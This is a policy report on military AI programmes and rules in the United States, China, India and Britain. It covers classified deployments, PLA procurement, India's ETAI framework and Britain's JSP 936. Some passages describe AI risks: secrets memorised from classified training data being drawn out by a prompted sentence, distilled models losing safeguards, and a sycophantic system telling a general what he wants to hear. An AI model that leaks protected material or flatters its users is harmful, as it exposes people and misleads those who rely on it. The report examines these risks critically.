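Stanley announced in March 2026 that the Pentagon was bringing several language models into government-owned environments and said that "engineering work has begun on these LLMs". The work seems to have been installation rather than training. Bloomberg, which interviewed him, described an effort to "install" a different model in place of Anthropic's, and Curry connected the work to OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

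Installing a model on a classified network takes a lot of engineering. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said in May that when the dispute with Anthropic began, he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily." Classified systems have elaborate protections, and engineers have to connect each new model to them, according to Defense One (2026).

The products that followed also came from companies. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programmes. The Pentagon may have trained another model in secret, but Stanley's statement is not good evidence that it did.

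### Training on classified data

The Pentagon's reported plan to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data drew immediate criticism, mainly because such a model could leak secrets to users without the right clearance.

Suppose a model is trained on an intelligence report that contains the sentence "Our source in the port authority is Daniel Reyes." During training, the model gets better at predicting each word from the words before it. If it learns this sentence well enough, a user who types "Our source in the port authority is" may get the name in reply. Rules that control access to the file could not stop this leak, because the user never opened the report. Deleting the file after training would not remove the name from the model.

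A model memorises only some of its training material, and its developers can't easily tell which secrets that includes. They can train it to refuse questions about sources, but a user may find another way to ask. The risk of a leak is smaller if every user is already cleared to see all of the training material, as a team of warhead designers might be.

Most organisations with this problem can avoid training on secrets. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes an alternative called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library that holds only documents she may see, then passes the relevant passages and her question to the model, which writes an answer. The system can then delete the exchange. If she asks about spies in China, the search finds nothing because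 her library has no files on them, and the model was not trained on those files either.

Retrieval is safer, but the model can use only what the search finds, and it doesn't acquire the judgement an experienced analyst develops from reading thousands of reports. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, called the choice "kind of a Catch-22", since a model trained on enough secret material to be useful may also retain too much of it. Retrieval seems the better default because an agency can correct a mistake in a library's access rules much more easily than it can remove a secret from a model's weights.

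The intelligence agencies' own models are the least visible part of the American effort. The systems German describes use commercial models, with other companies supplying the secure software around them. In 2024, for instance, Palantir and Amazon provided the infrastructure that brought Claude onto classified networks. An agency could still fine-tune an open-weight model on its own reports, and it might keep even the model's existence secret, because knowing what the model was trained to do could help an adversary work out what the agency collects.

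## What is China building for its military, and under what rules?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), builds some AI systems in its own academies and buys many more from state-owned and private companies. China's rules for commercial chatbots apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover these systems. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which publishes little about how it tests AI.

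American departments and companies often announce their military AI projects. Most of the public evidence about China's projects comes from research papers, patents, and notices in which the PLA invites bids or names the winners.

### Who builds it?

The PLA has its own research bodies, including the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defence Technology. It also relies on large state-owned arms companies and a group of public universities with close ties to the defence industry. Since 2007, the government has encouraged civilian companies and universities to do defence work under a policy called military-civil fusion.

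The best measure of each group's share comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on the 338 of 1,560 winners that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

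The state-owned companies' contracts were worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the other companies. The most successful, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), won 90 contracts. So the PLA buys AI from many small private suppliers but gives the most valuable contracts to its traditional arms makers.

These figures leave out all classified contracts. The awards that stated a price came to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The PLA also uses public notices partly to reach companies that are new to defence work, so the notices may exaggerate how much private firms contribute. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about their own ownership, so a firm with hidden state links would count as private.

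State ownership also makes it harder to say which systems are government-built. CETC is a company that sells products to the PLA, but the state owns both. A model that CETC trains for the PLA could count as either a contractor's product or a state-built system.

### What has the PLA asked for?

In another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined what the PLA wanted to buy, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

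Many requests were for software that combines data from different sensors to find and track targets, especially ships and submarines. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from news and social media. One described a "fake sample library" of video, audio and images, with tools to replace people's faces in videos.

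Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably prototypes. None was for a major weapons system.

A request shows what part of the PLA wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it. An award notice is somewhat better evidence because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier, though the product may still have failed or gone unused. Other researchers would also struggle to check the second study, since the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because they considered them sensitive.

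### From Llama to DeepSeek

The best-known Chinese military language model is ChatBIT, which researchers including members of the Academy of Military Sciences described in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions and analyse public intelligence. According to The Decoder, they used 100,000 records of military conversations. ChatBIT counts as state-built in this report because a military body changed the model and controlled the result.

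ChatBIT was probably not a very powerful model. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that it beat a similar model, Vicuna-13B, on two standard scores, BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. A model could score well on these even if it gave a missile's range as 3,000 kilometres instead of 300 in an otherwise identical sentence, a mistake that could matter a great deal in a war.

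Vicuna's reputation also made ChatBIT sound better than the evidence justified. Vicuna had supposedly reached about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but beating Vicuna on some military questions doesn't show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4 in general. Daily Maverick (2024) noted that the researchers did not explain how they defined performance or say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

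Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once the researchers had the weights. Engineers at a state-owned aircraft maker also used a Llama model to plan radar jamming. In their simulation, it improved the jamming score by roughly 25–31%, but they did not test it against a real radar.

By 2025 the PLA could use strong open-weight models from Chinese companies. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Chinese military researchers liked that DeepSeek needed less computing power than its rivals and could run on Chinese chips.

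The number of DeepSeek tenders is uncertain. Cheung and Lau wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, and shared their findings with Reuters before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, but it found about a dozen naming DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. Even dozens would be very few on a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The tenders show that parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek, but not how widely soldiers use it.

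A US congressional report from November 2026 describes the PLA's interest in more Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes the report, which found that the PLA has explored running such models on isolated networks to write software. The report also describes uses in cyber exercises and military medicine. Its Republican sponsors want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to stress the military links, but they do cite procurement records.

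Some Chinese military researchers have used American models to train their own through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. One PLA cyber-warfare unit judged outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. It had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used them to train a Chinese model to run entirely inside military networks. Anthropic warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards.

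Papers and patents show what researchers have tried or proposed, but authors have reasons to make their results sound impressive, and the most sensitive work may never be published. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a 2024 patent application from a state-owned defence institute for a language model trained on intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals and satellites, among others. The institute could have applied without building the model. If built, it would carry the same risk of leaks as the models the Pentagon reportedly plans to train on classified data.

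### What rules apply to AI companies?

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They require companies to use lawful training data, protect users' personal information and prevent illegal content, including content that threatens the state. Article 17 also requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the internet regulator if their service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

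A 2024 technical standard describes what the assessment should involve. The company writes a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs a set of legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The government made this document a national standard in 2025.

The Interim Measures would not apply to an internal military system. Article 2 limits them to the use of generative AI to provide "services to the public" in mainland China. It says they "do not apply" to companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. DeepSeek therefore has to follow the rules for its public chatbot, but a military academy can run the same model on its own network without an assessment or a filing.

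Article 2 does not mention the military. It exempts systems based on who can use them, regardless of who built them or whether they are for war. A bank's private chatbot is exempt because it is not offered to the public, and the internal DeepSeek tools that some Chinese police forces are testing would be exempt for the same reason.

More recent rules have much the same gap. Since September 2025, China has required online services covered by its earlier rules on algorithms and generative AI to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The deepfake system requested by the PLA would fall outside this requirement if the military kept it for its own use. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 set general aims for the state to improve AI ethics rules and monitor risks more closely, but they include no tests that a military model would have to pass.

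Extending the Interim Measures to the PLA would not necessarily make its systems much safer. Testing whether a chatbot refuses banned questions doesn't show whether a model will mistake a fishing boat for a warship, so the military would need its own tests for that.

### Who makes the rules for the military?

Under Article 54 of China's 2021 Data Security Law, the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for protecting military data. The Cybersecurity Law has a similar clause for military networks. The same body therefore commands the armed forces and writes these rules for them, and outsiders may never see the rules, though neither clause gives the military unlimited freedom to use AI. China also lacks the independent courts and press that might expose a failure to follow the rules.

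China's Central Military Commission is a Communist Party body, and its authority rests on the principle that "the Party commands the gun". In 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* described a military project in which researchers gave a computer program supreme command in large simulated wars but confined it to the laboratory. Command of the real armed forces belongs to the commission, so giving a machine that power would violate a basic rule of Chinese politics as well as create a military risk.

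The commission has shrunk. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into two of the commission's most experienced generals. By August the only members left were President Xi Jinping and a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field, according to Lim (2026) in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

The commission has rules for testing military equipment in general, and a new version took effect in February 2022. If it has also written test standards or ethical rules specifically for AI, they don't appear to be public. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" in July 2026. He was talking about building up the armed forces as a whole, and he did not say what an AI system would have to do to pass.

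In international talks, China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them extremely narrowly. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2018 listed five features of such a weapon. It would have to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill without regard to conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would not meet this definition if its operators could call it back. China could therefore support such a ban and still build weapons that many people would consider autonomous.

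### Does the PLA worry about unreliable AI?

Chinese military writers have worried about AI's reliability for years, and some have criticized the military's standards for it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, whose writers doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war and thought the military's standards and testing were too weak.

Military researchers raised more specific problems once they began to test DeepSeek, and they published their criticisms openly. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese military papers which found that one version sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that some tests used too few examples to be convincing. Some also feared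 that commanders would be unable to explain how the model reached a decision, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

The military's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, has also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It called the problem a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). If a general already believes that the enemy will attack from the north, a sycophantic system might emphasise the reports that support him and play down the rest, so he would become more confident without learning anything.

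The PLA does have concerns about safety, and the public evidence contains many warnings and proposals. But it contains very little of the detail that a standard would give a developer, such as which tests to run, what score to reach and who can stop the system if it fails. The commission may have classified standards, though the complaints from 2020 to 2022 suggest that any such standards were not good enough at the time.

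The PLA Daily's most consistent position is that humans should make the final decision. An article published on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that said a human commander has final authority over AI.

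Most of that increase happened because the newspaper published more about AI. Its articles on the subject rose from 967 to 2,513 a year, while the share that affirmed human authority grew only from about 5% to 6%. Lim also points out that the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper. The articles are good evidence of the official position, but they can't show what officers believe or what they would do in a war.

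Other military writers want to give AI a larger role. In August 2026 a major general who runs a PLA engineering university argued in a Chinese military journal for using AI to automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story. Another article in the journal proposed that people and machines make decisions together.

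The PLA's leaders don't fully trust the judgement of their own officers, which gives them another, unusual reason to want AI advice. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust helps to explain the many requests for decision-support software. Lim makes a similar argument about Xi, who has removed experienced commanders while pushing the military to adopt AI. Those removals weaken the safeguard that the PLA Daily keeps promising, because an inexperienced officer may have the formal power to reject a machine's plan but is less likely to notice when the plan is wrong.

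## What is India building for defence, and under what rules?

India has two separate AI efforts. The electronics and IT ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, which helps companies and universities build general-purpose models for civilian use. The defence ministry's laboratories, state-owned arms makers and army software teams build tools for surveillance, intelligence and targeting. The two efforts began to merge in October 2026, when Sarvam, a start-up that the mission supports, agreed to build AI for all three armed services.

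India has published more than China about how its military should evaluate AI systems. But no Indian law requires the armed forces to apply the published principles, and companies also have few AI-specific duties.

### Public money for civilian models

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). The mission allots ₹4,563 crore to computing power, ₹1,971 crore to a centre for developing Indian models, and ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the total, to safe and trusted AI, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

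By November 2026 the government had approved 20 models from 12 developers, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Sarvam and BharatGen have each released several, while some other developers expect to need another 12 to 15 months. An unnamed official told the newspaper that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The article does not name the tests behind this figure, so it is hard to interpret.

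Most of these are commercial models, trained by companies with a public subsidy. BharatGen is closer to a state-built system, because it grew out of a government-funded project led by IIT Bombay, a public university. A minister told parliament that BharatGen would finish text models in all 22 of India's officially listed languages that February, according to DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026).

The government now wants its defence bodies to consider these models too. The defence bodies are already developing their own language models for air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Officials told Business Standard that the government might also ask critical departments to stop using foreign frontier models.

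In February 2026, Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at the defence ministry's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), told the news agency ANI that India had to be "very sure about the trustworthiness" of the models it adopted and could not depend on models from abroad, according to Asianet Newsable. In practice, India has depended on foreign models. Gowri (2025) wrote in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an air power think tank in New Delhi, that India was using open-source language models on Western cloud services.

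Running these open-weight models on Indian computers would remove much of the risk of losing access. It would not resolve Kaushik's worry, because a developer could have trained a hidden flaw into the weights. An Indian developer is less likely to do that on purpose, but its models can still have accidental flaws, so they need testing too.

### What do the armed forces have?

DRDO has several AI laboratories, including the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Kaushik said the organisation was adding AI to almost everything it develops, wherever it has data to analyse, but DRDO has publicly described few of these systems in detail. The parliamentary committee mentions a DRDO system called ATMAN AI, which looks for signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A defence laboratory built it, but its intended users are doctors.

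State-owned arms companies also build defence AI. In August 2022 the government told parliament that they had completed 40 of the 70 defence AI projects assigned to them, according to India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*. Soldiers may not be using all of the completed projects.

The table lists the main programmes that officials, companies or the press have described. A dash means that these accounts give no budget.

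| Programme | What it does | Who builds it | Budget | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAS | Collates and analyses electronic intelligence | Indian developers, not named | – | Used in the 2025 conflict |
| Trinetra | Helps commanders follow events on the battlefield | Indian developers, not named | – | Used in the 2025 conflict |
| Weather application | Forecasts wind and other conditions 48 hours ahead for artillery | The army | – | Used in the 2025 conflict |
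| Military language models | Run on isolated military computers | Defence bodies, including the army | – | In development |
| Project Ekam | A secure platform for open-source and Indian models | Start-ups and small firms compete for grants | Up to ₹25 crore per project | Announced |
| Bharat Electronics' AI centre in Pune | Develops AI at a state-owned arms maker | Bharat Electronics | – | Opened February 2026 |
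| Defence AI centre of excellence | Would develop military uses of AI | The defence ministry and start-ups | ₹300 crore | Under discussion in April 2026 |
| Sarvam agreement | Decision support, training and operations for all three services | Sarvam | – | Signed October 2026 |

The planned programmes are less certain than the table may suggest. *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026) describes talks about the centre of excellence, not a signed contract. The details of Ekam come from *Project Ekam*, a post by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned arms maker, launched its own AI policy when it opened its centre (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026).

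### AI in the 2025 conflict with Pakistan

The most detailed account of Indian military AI in combat comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni. He ran the army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. In October 2025, he told reporters that the army had combined 23 applications to follow the battlefield and assess damage after strikes, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*.

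One tool predicted where Pakistani guns and missile units would be. The army gave it 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements and combined its predictions with live information. Sahni said the tool was 94% accurate and that a human remained "in the loop" for strikes.

He did not explain how the army calculated that figure, which could mean very different things. Suppose the tool examines 1,000 sites, 50 of which hide a gun, and classifies 94% of each kind correctly. It would find 47 of the guns but also flag 57 of the 950 empty sites, so more than half of the sites it flagged would be empty. The figure could instead mean that 94% of the flagged sites had a gun. That would be far more impressive, but it would not measure how many guns the tool missed. Sahni had also been in charge of the systems he was describing, and the army has not published data that would let anyone else check.

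Sahni said the army's tools were meant for all of India's borders, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). He expected a military language model to be working within about six months, by April 2026. The army does not appear to have announced that the model has entered service, and in November 2026 an official still described the defence sector's language models as under development.

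### Sarvam's agreement with the military

Sarvam signed its agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the headquarters that coordinates the army, navy and air force. The company will design and install AI applications and then provide technical support. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reported that the work would use the company's foundation models, including Sarvam 105B. A separate division named Chanakya, firewalled from the rest of the company, will do the work. The agreement lasts five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

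The ministry's priorities extend well beyond office work to finding targets and combining data along the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. Humans are to oversee operational decisions, and the software is to run on "sovereign infrastructure", which presumably means computers under Indian control.

The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it sets out plans for several projects but does not show that Sarvam has delivered anything. It is also unclear who will hold the model's weights. If the military controls its own customised copy, the system will be state-built. If Sarvam keeps control, India will have replaced a foreign vendor with a domestic one, and could one day face a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

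The promise of human oversight also leaves room for a lot of automation. Gowri recommends three stages as confidence in a system grows. People first check its output, then supervise it and step in only when necessary, and eventually let it run with minimal human involvement. This is a sensible way to introduce software that sorts maintenance records, but for targeting it is hard to decide how much evidence would justify each step towards autonomy, and who would judge that evidence.

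### A framework for trustworthy AI

In October 2024, DRDO launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework, which its Scientific Analysis Group developed for the armed forces. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy (DRDO, 2024). General Anil Chauhan, then the head of the armed forces, stressed that systems must work as intended and resist enemy attacks.

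The framework defines criteria for each principle and provides guidelines on the measures developers should take at each stage of building a system. Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, described it as a risk-based assessment, which normally means that more dangerous systems face stricter checks.

The launch announcement does not list the criteria, which matter more than the principles. Nearly everyone agrees that tank-recognition software should be robust, but a useful criterion would give the developer something to measure, such as how far accuracy may fall when the tank is behind smoke or under a camouflage net. By February 2026 DRDO had also written guidelines for checking and validating AI systems.

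The framework doesn't seem to bind anyone. A year after the framework was launched, Gowri found that India's defence AI governance had no explicit, enforceable rules or statutory penalties and relied on defence organisations' internal practices. The law firm JSA also calls the lack of legal enforceability a weakness.

The ministry could fix part of this without a new law by making the criteria a requirement in supplier contracts. Its procurement procedure already has a chapter covering projects whose main product is AI. The April 2024 revision came six months before the framework, so it could not have included such a requirement.

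Another weakness is that DRDO wrote the framework, promised to play a key role in implementing it, and builds many of the systems it would cover. Its engineers would sometimes be assessing their colleagues' work, though they may well be the best people for the job. DRDO does not appear to have published an assessment of any named system, and it is largely exempt from India's freedom of information law.

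Lawyers have proposed two remedies. The law firm JSA reports that experts want a separate regulator for defence AI, so the organisation building a system would no longer be the one checking it. *Bharat for AI Enabling Frameworks for Trust* (2026), by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, proposes defence-specific tests of whether a system complies with the laws of war and Indian law, and whether it is accurate, reliable and unbiased. Accuracy is the easiest of these to score. Legal compliance is harder because whether an attack is lawful often depends on what a commander knew at the time and how many civilians were nearby. A model could therefore do well on written examples and still give unlawful advice in a real battle.

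### The council and the project agency

In February 2019, the Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019) set up two bodies to direct India's military AI. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, whose members include the three service chiefs, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the national cyber security coordinator, and people from industry and universities. The council is supposed to meet twice a year. Below it, the Defence AI Project Agency sets technical standards and checks that projects finish on time and within budget.

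The order required each service to set aside ₹100 crore (about $14 million at the time) a year for AI over five years, and gave the agency the same amount. The total for the three services and the agency is ₹2,000 crore, roughly a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. This is planned spending, and it excludes AI bought as part of larger weapons projects.

One of the council's seven listed duties is to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured" use of AI. Under the order, the council must also focus on "high quality and speedy adoption" of AI at scale. The same people are therefore responsible for spreading the technology quickly and for noticing when it is unsafe. The outside members might raise objections, but the order neither requires the council to publish its reviews nor gives it an independent testing staff.

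The two bodies have not produced a common system either. Gowri found that defence and intelligence organisations were still building AI separately, without shared standards for exchanging data. This makes safety work harder, because the army may never hear about a fault that the navy finds in its software.

### Do companies face stricter rules?

The government published its AI governance guidelines for the wider economy in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness, "innovation over restraint", and safety and sustainability. The guidelines also recommend new institutions, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

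DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* pointed out that the guidelines create no duties a regulator could enforce. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, wrote that they let the government meet the need for a framework before its February 2026 AI summit but "do not achieve much" beyond that. Companies still have to obey India's other laws, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes the resulting system as fragmented. But the guidelines do not require companies to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities or publish system cards.

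The gap between the AI safety duties of the Indian state and those of Indian companies is small, mainly because companies have so few. The military's standard may even be more demanding on paper, since the ETAI guidelines set out specific measures for developers to take while they build a system, which is more than the civilian guidelines require.

The gap is wider for personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to protect people's data and, in most cases, to get their consent before using it, with fines of up to ₹250 crore. Rules made in November 2025 gave companies up to 18 months to prepare for the main duties. But under Section 17, the central government can exempt any state body by official notice, on grounds that include national security and public order. An exempt agency could train a model on citizens' phone records or photographs without following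 the act, although it would still have to respect the constitutional right to privacy.

The exemption depends on which body uses the data and why, not on who built the model. The act places most of its duties on the organisation that decides how to use personal data, rather than on a contractor that processes it. If the government exempted the army, Sarvam would probably have few duties under the act when handling data for the army, but it would still have to follow the act when running a chatbot for the public.

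Secrecy will also prevent researchers from testing the version of Sarvam's models that Chanakya adapts to help find targets, even though a flaw in it could kill someone. They can test the models Sarvam has released to the public and embarrass the company if they find a serious flaw. The law does not mention this difference.

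## What are Britain and France building, and under what rules?

Britain relies heavily on suppliers for its military AI and has a detailed written procedure for approving it. France set up an agency inside its defence ministry to build AI, and the ministry also uses models from Mistral, a French company. Both governments worry about depending on American technology.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

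Several parts of Britain's Ministry of Defence share responsibility for AI. The Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit writes policy, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research. The army, navy and air force also run their own projects.

The most ambitious British project is the Digital Targeting Web, which came out of the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review. According to POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, it will connect many existing and new systems. Sensors will detect possible threats, software will help people decide what to do, and the system will pass their orders to a ship, aircraft or gun. If a radar picked up a suspected tank, for example, the software would show the commander that a drone was close enough to confirm the sighting, then suggest the best weapon nearby.

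The government promised a basic version in 2026 and full delivery in 2027. The military has tested a first version in Norway with the UK Commando Force, according to Janes. The army also tried a prototype of its contribution, Project Asgard, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025.

The Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for the web when it announced the project. Janes reports that the ministry's later investment plan sets aside £740 million to connect the sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2029/30. Another £420 million is for the Digital Backbone, the shared networks and data services that the web needs. The plan commits at least £17 billion to the two programmes between 2030 and 2035. POST warns that work on the backbone has run behind schedule, which could delay the web too.

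Several companies will develop parts of the web, so Britain could end up in the Pentagon's position with Maven, a platform that the government paid for but Palantir owns. Britain's rules recommend, but don't require, that contracts settle who owns the data, algorithms and models.

### Intelligence and civilian AI

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has said less about what it builds. Its 2021 paper on AI ethics described uses such as tracing human trafficking networks and detecting disinformation. The paper focused on uses and principles, so readers can learn little from it about which models GCHQ trains and which it buys. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and has its own surveillance laws and commissioners, so the defence ministry's AI rules don't govern it.

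The British government's Sovereign AI Unit is a civilian body with up to £500 million to support domestic AI companies and research. One of its first investments, OpenBind, produces data for discovering new drugs. The unit could still help the military indirectly if a company it supports later sells to the armed forces, as Sarvam has done in India.

### How JSP 936 works

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its main AI rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

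Each major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and 17 organisations had done so by October 2025, including the one that makes the country's nuclear warheads. A team building software to spot tanks in drone video, for example, has to identify its officer. These officers make sure that the right checks exist, but they don't test systems themselves. The people running the project remain responsible for most risks and have to pass the serious ones upwards. If a research team hands the software to another organisation, the officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it.

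The team then assesses the ethical risks. It has to consider everyone the software could affect, including civilians and the people the military is targeting. It rates the overall risk by how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers "by exception" |
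| Major | A senior body covering the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The army, navy or other organisation responsible, which can delegate the decision |

Ministers don't have to approve every high-risk system. The directive calls for special attention to AI in weapons and to "novel and contentious" uses, but it doesn't always require a minister to decide on them.

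The rating also depends on how well the team expects its safeguards to work. The tank software might be a severe risk if it could order a strike by itself, but only a moderate one if an officer checked every picture. At the moderate rating, the army could approve it without asking anyone more senior. But if the officer gets 200 alerts an hour and accepts them all without checking, the rating was too low and someone more senior should have made the decision.

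The team must define the conditions in which the software is meant to work, analyse the hazards, and record where its data came from. It must also supply information that lets others judge the risk of using the model, and the directive recommends including the model's known errors and weaknesses. If the team trained the software on pictures of European woodland, for instance, a commander in a desert needs to know that nobody has shown it works there. This documentation contains some of the same information as a company's system card, but the directive doesn't require the ministry to publish it.

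The team must keep separate data for training the model, testing it during development and verifying the result, and a different team does the final verification. Otherwise, developers could keep adjusting the model until it passes the final test, and it might do well only on that test. Once the software is in use, staff must monitor its performance and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable limits.

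JSP 936 calls for the same level of confidence in a system whether the ministry built it or bought it. The system's purpose matters more. The rules cover a language model that helps with personnel decisions, but not Microsoft's Copilot when staff use it for low-risk office work. The ministry can therefore apply the rules to a commercial model, although it may struggle to get enough evidence from the supplier.

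Teams can depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive's cover note calls many requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state" because the ministry was still developing the tools teams would need to meet them.

### Does anyone outside the ministry check?

JSP 936 doesn't require anyone outside the ministry to verify that a team has followed it. Each defence organisation's board must annually send the second permanent under secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The directive recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects, but the checker can work for the ministry.

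Outsiders have some influence through the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members include academics and people from industry and civil society. It had met ten times by October 2025 and had reviewed draft policies and some real cases. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency explaining how they were applying the directive. The panel can criticise what it hears, but it only advises and doesn't certify systems.

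The main directive is public, unlike many military AI rules. But the second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not public when researchers working with the ministry's laboratory compiled *Supporting Resources* for project teams. Without it, it's hard to tell how a team decides whether a risk is moderate or severe.

Britain also has a public register of algorithms that government bodies use. Central departments must publish records for tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The records describe what a tool does, how people use it and who is responsible for it. Departments can withhold information on grounds such as national security.

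A tool that helps the Ministry of Defence sort job applications might therefore belong on the register, while the tank-spotting software probably would not. Like JSP 936, the register treats government-built and company-built tools the same. But it is likely to leave out the most dangerous military systems, which are the ones JSP 936 regulates most strictly.

### Is the British procedure working?

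The fullest account of progress is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first annual statements from defence organisations. It describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". All the organisations said they were short of qualified people, which the report calls the most significant challenge.

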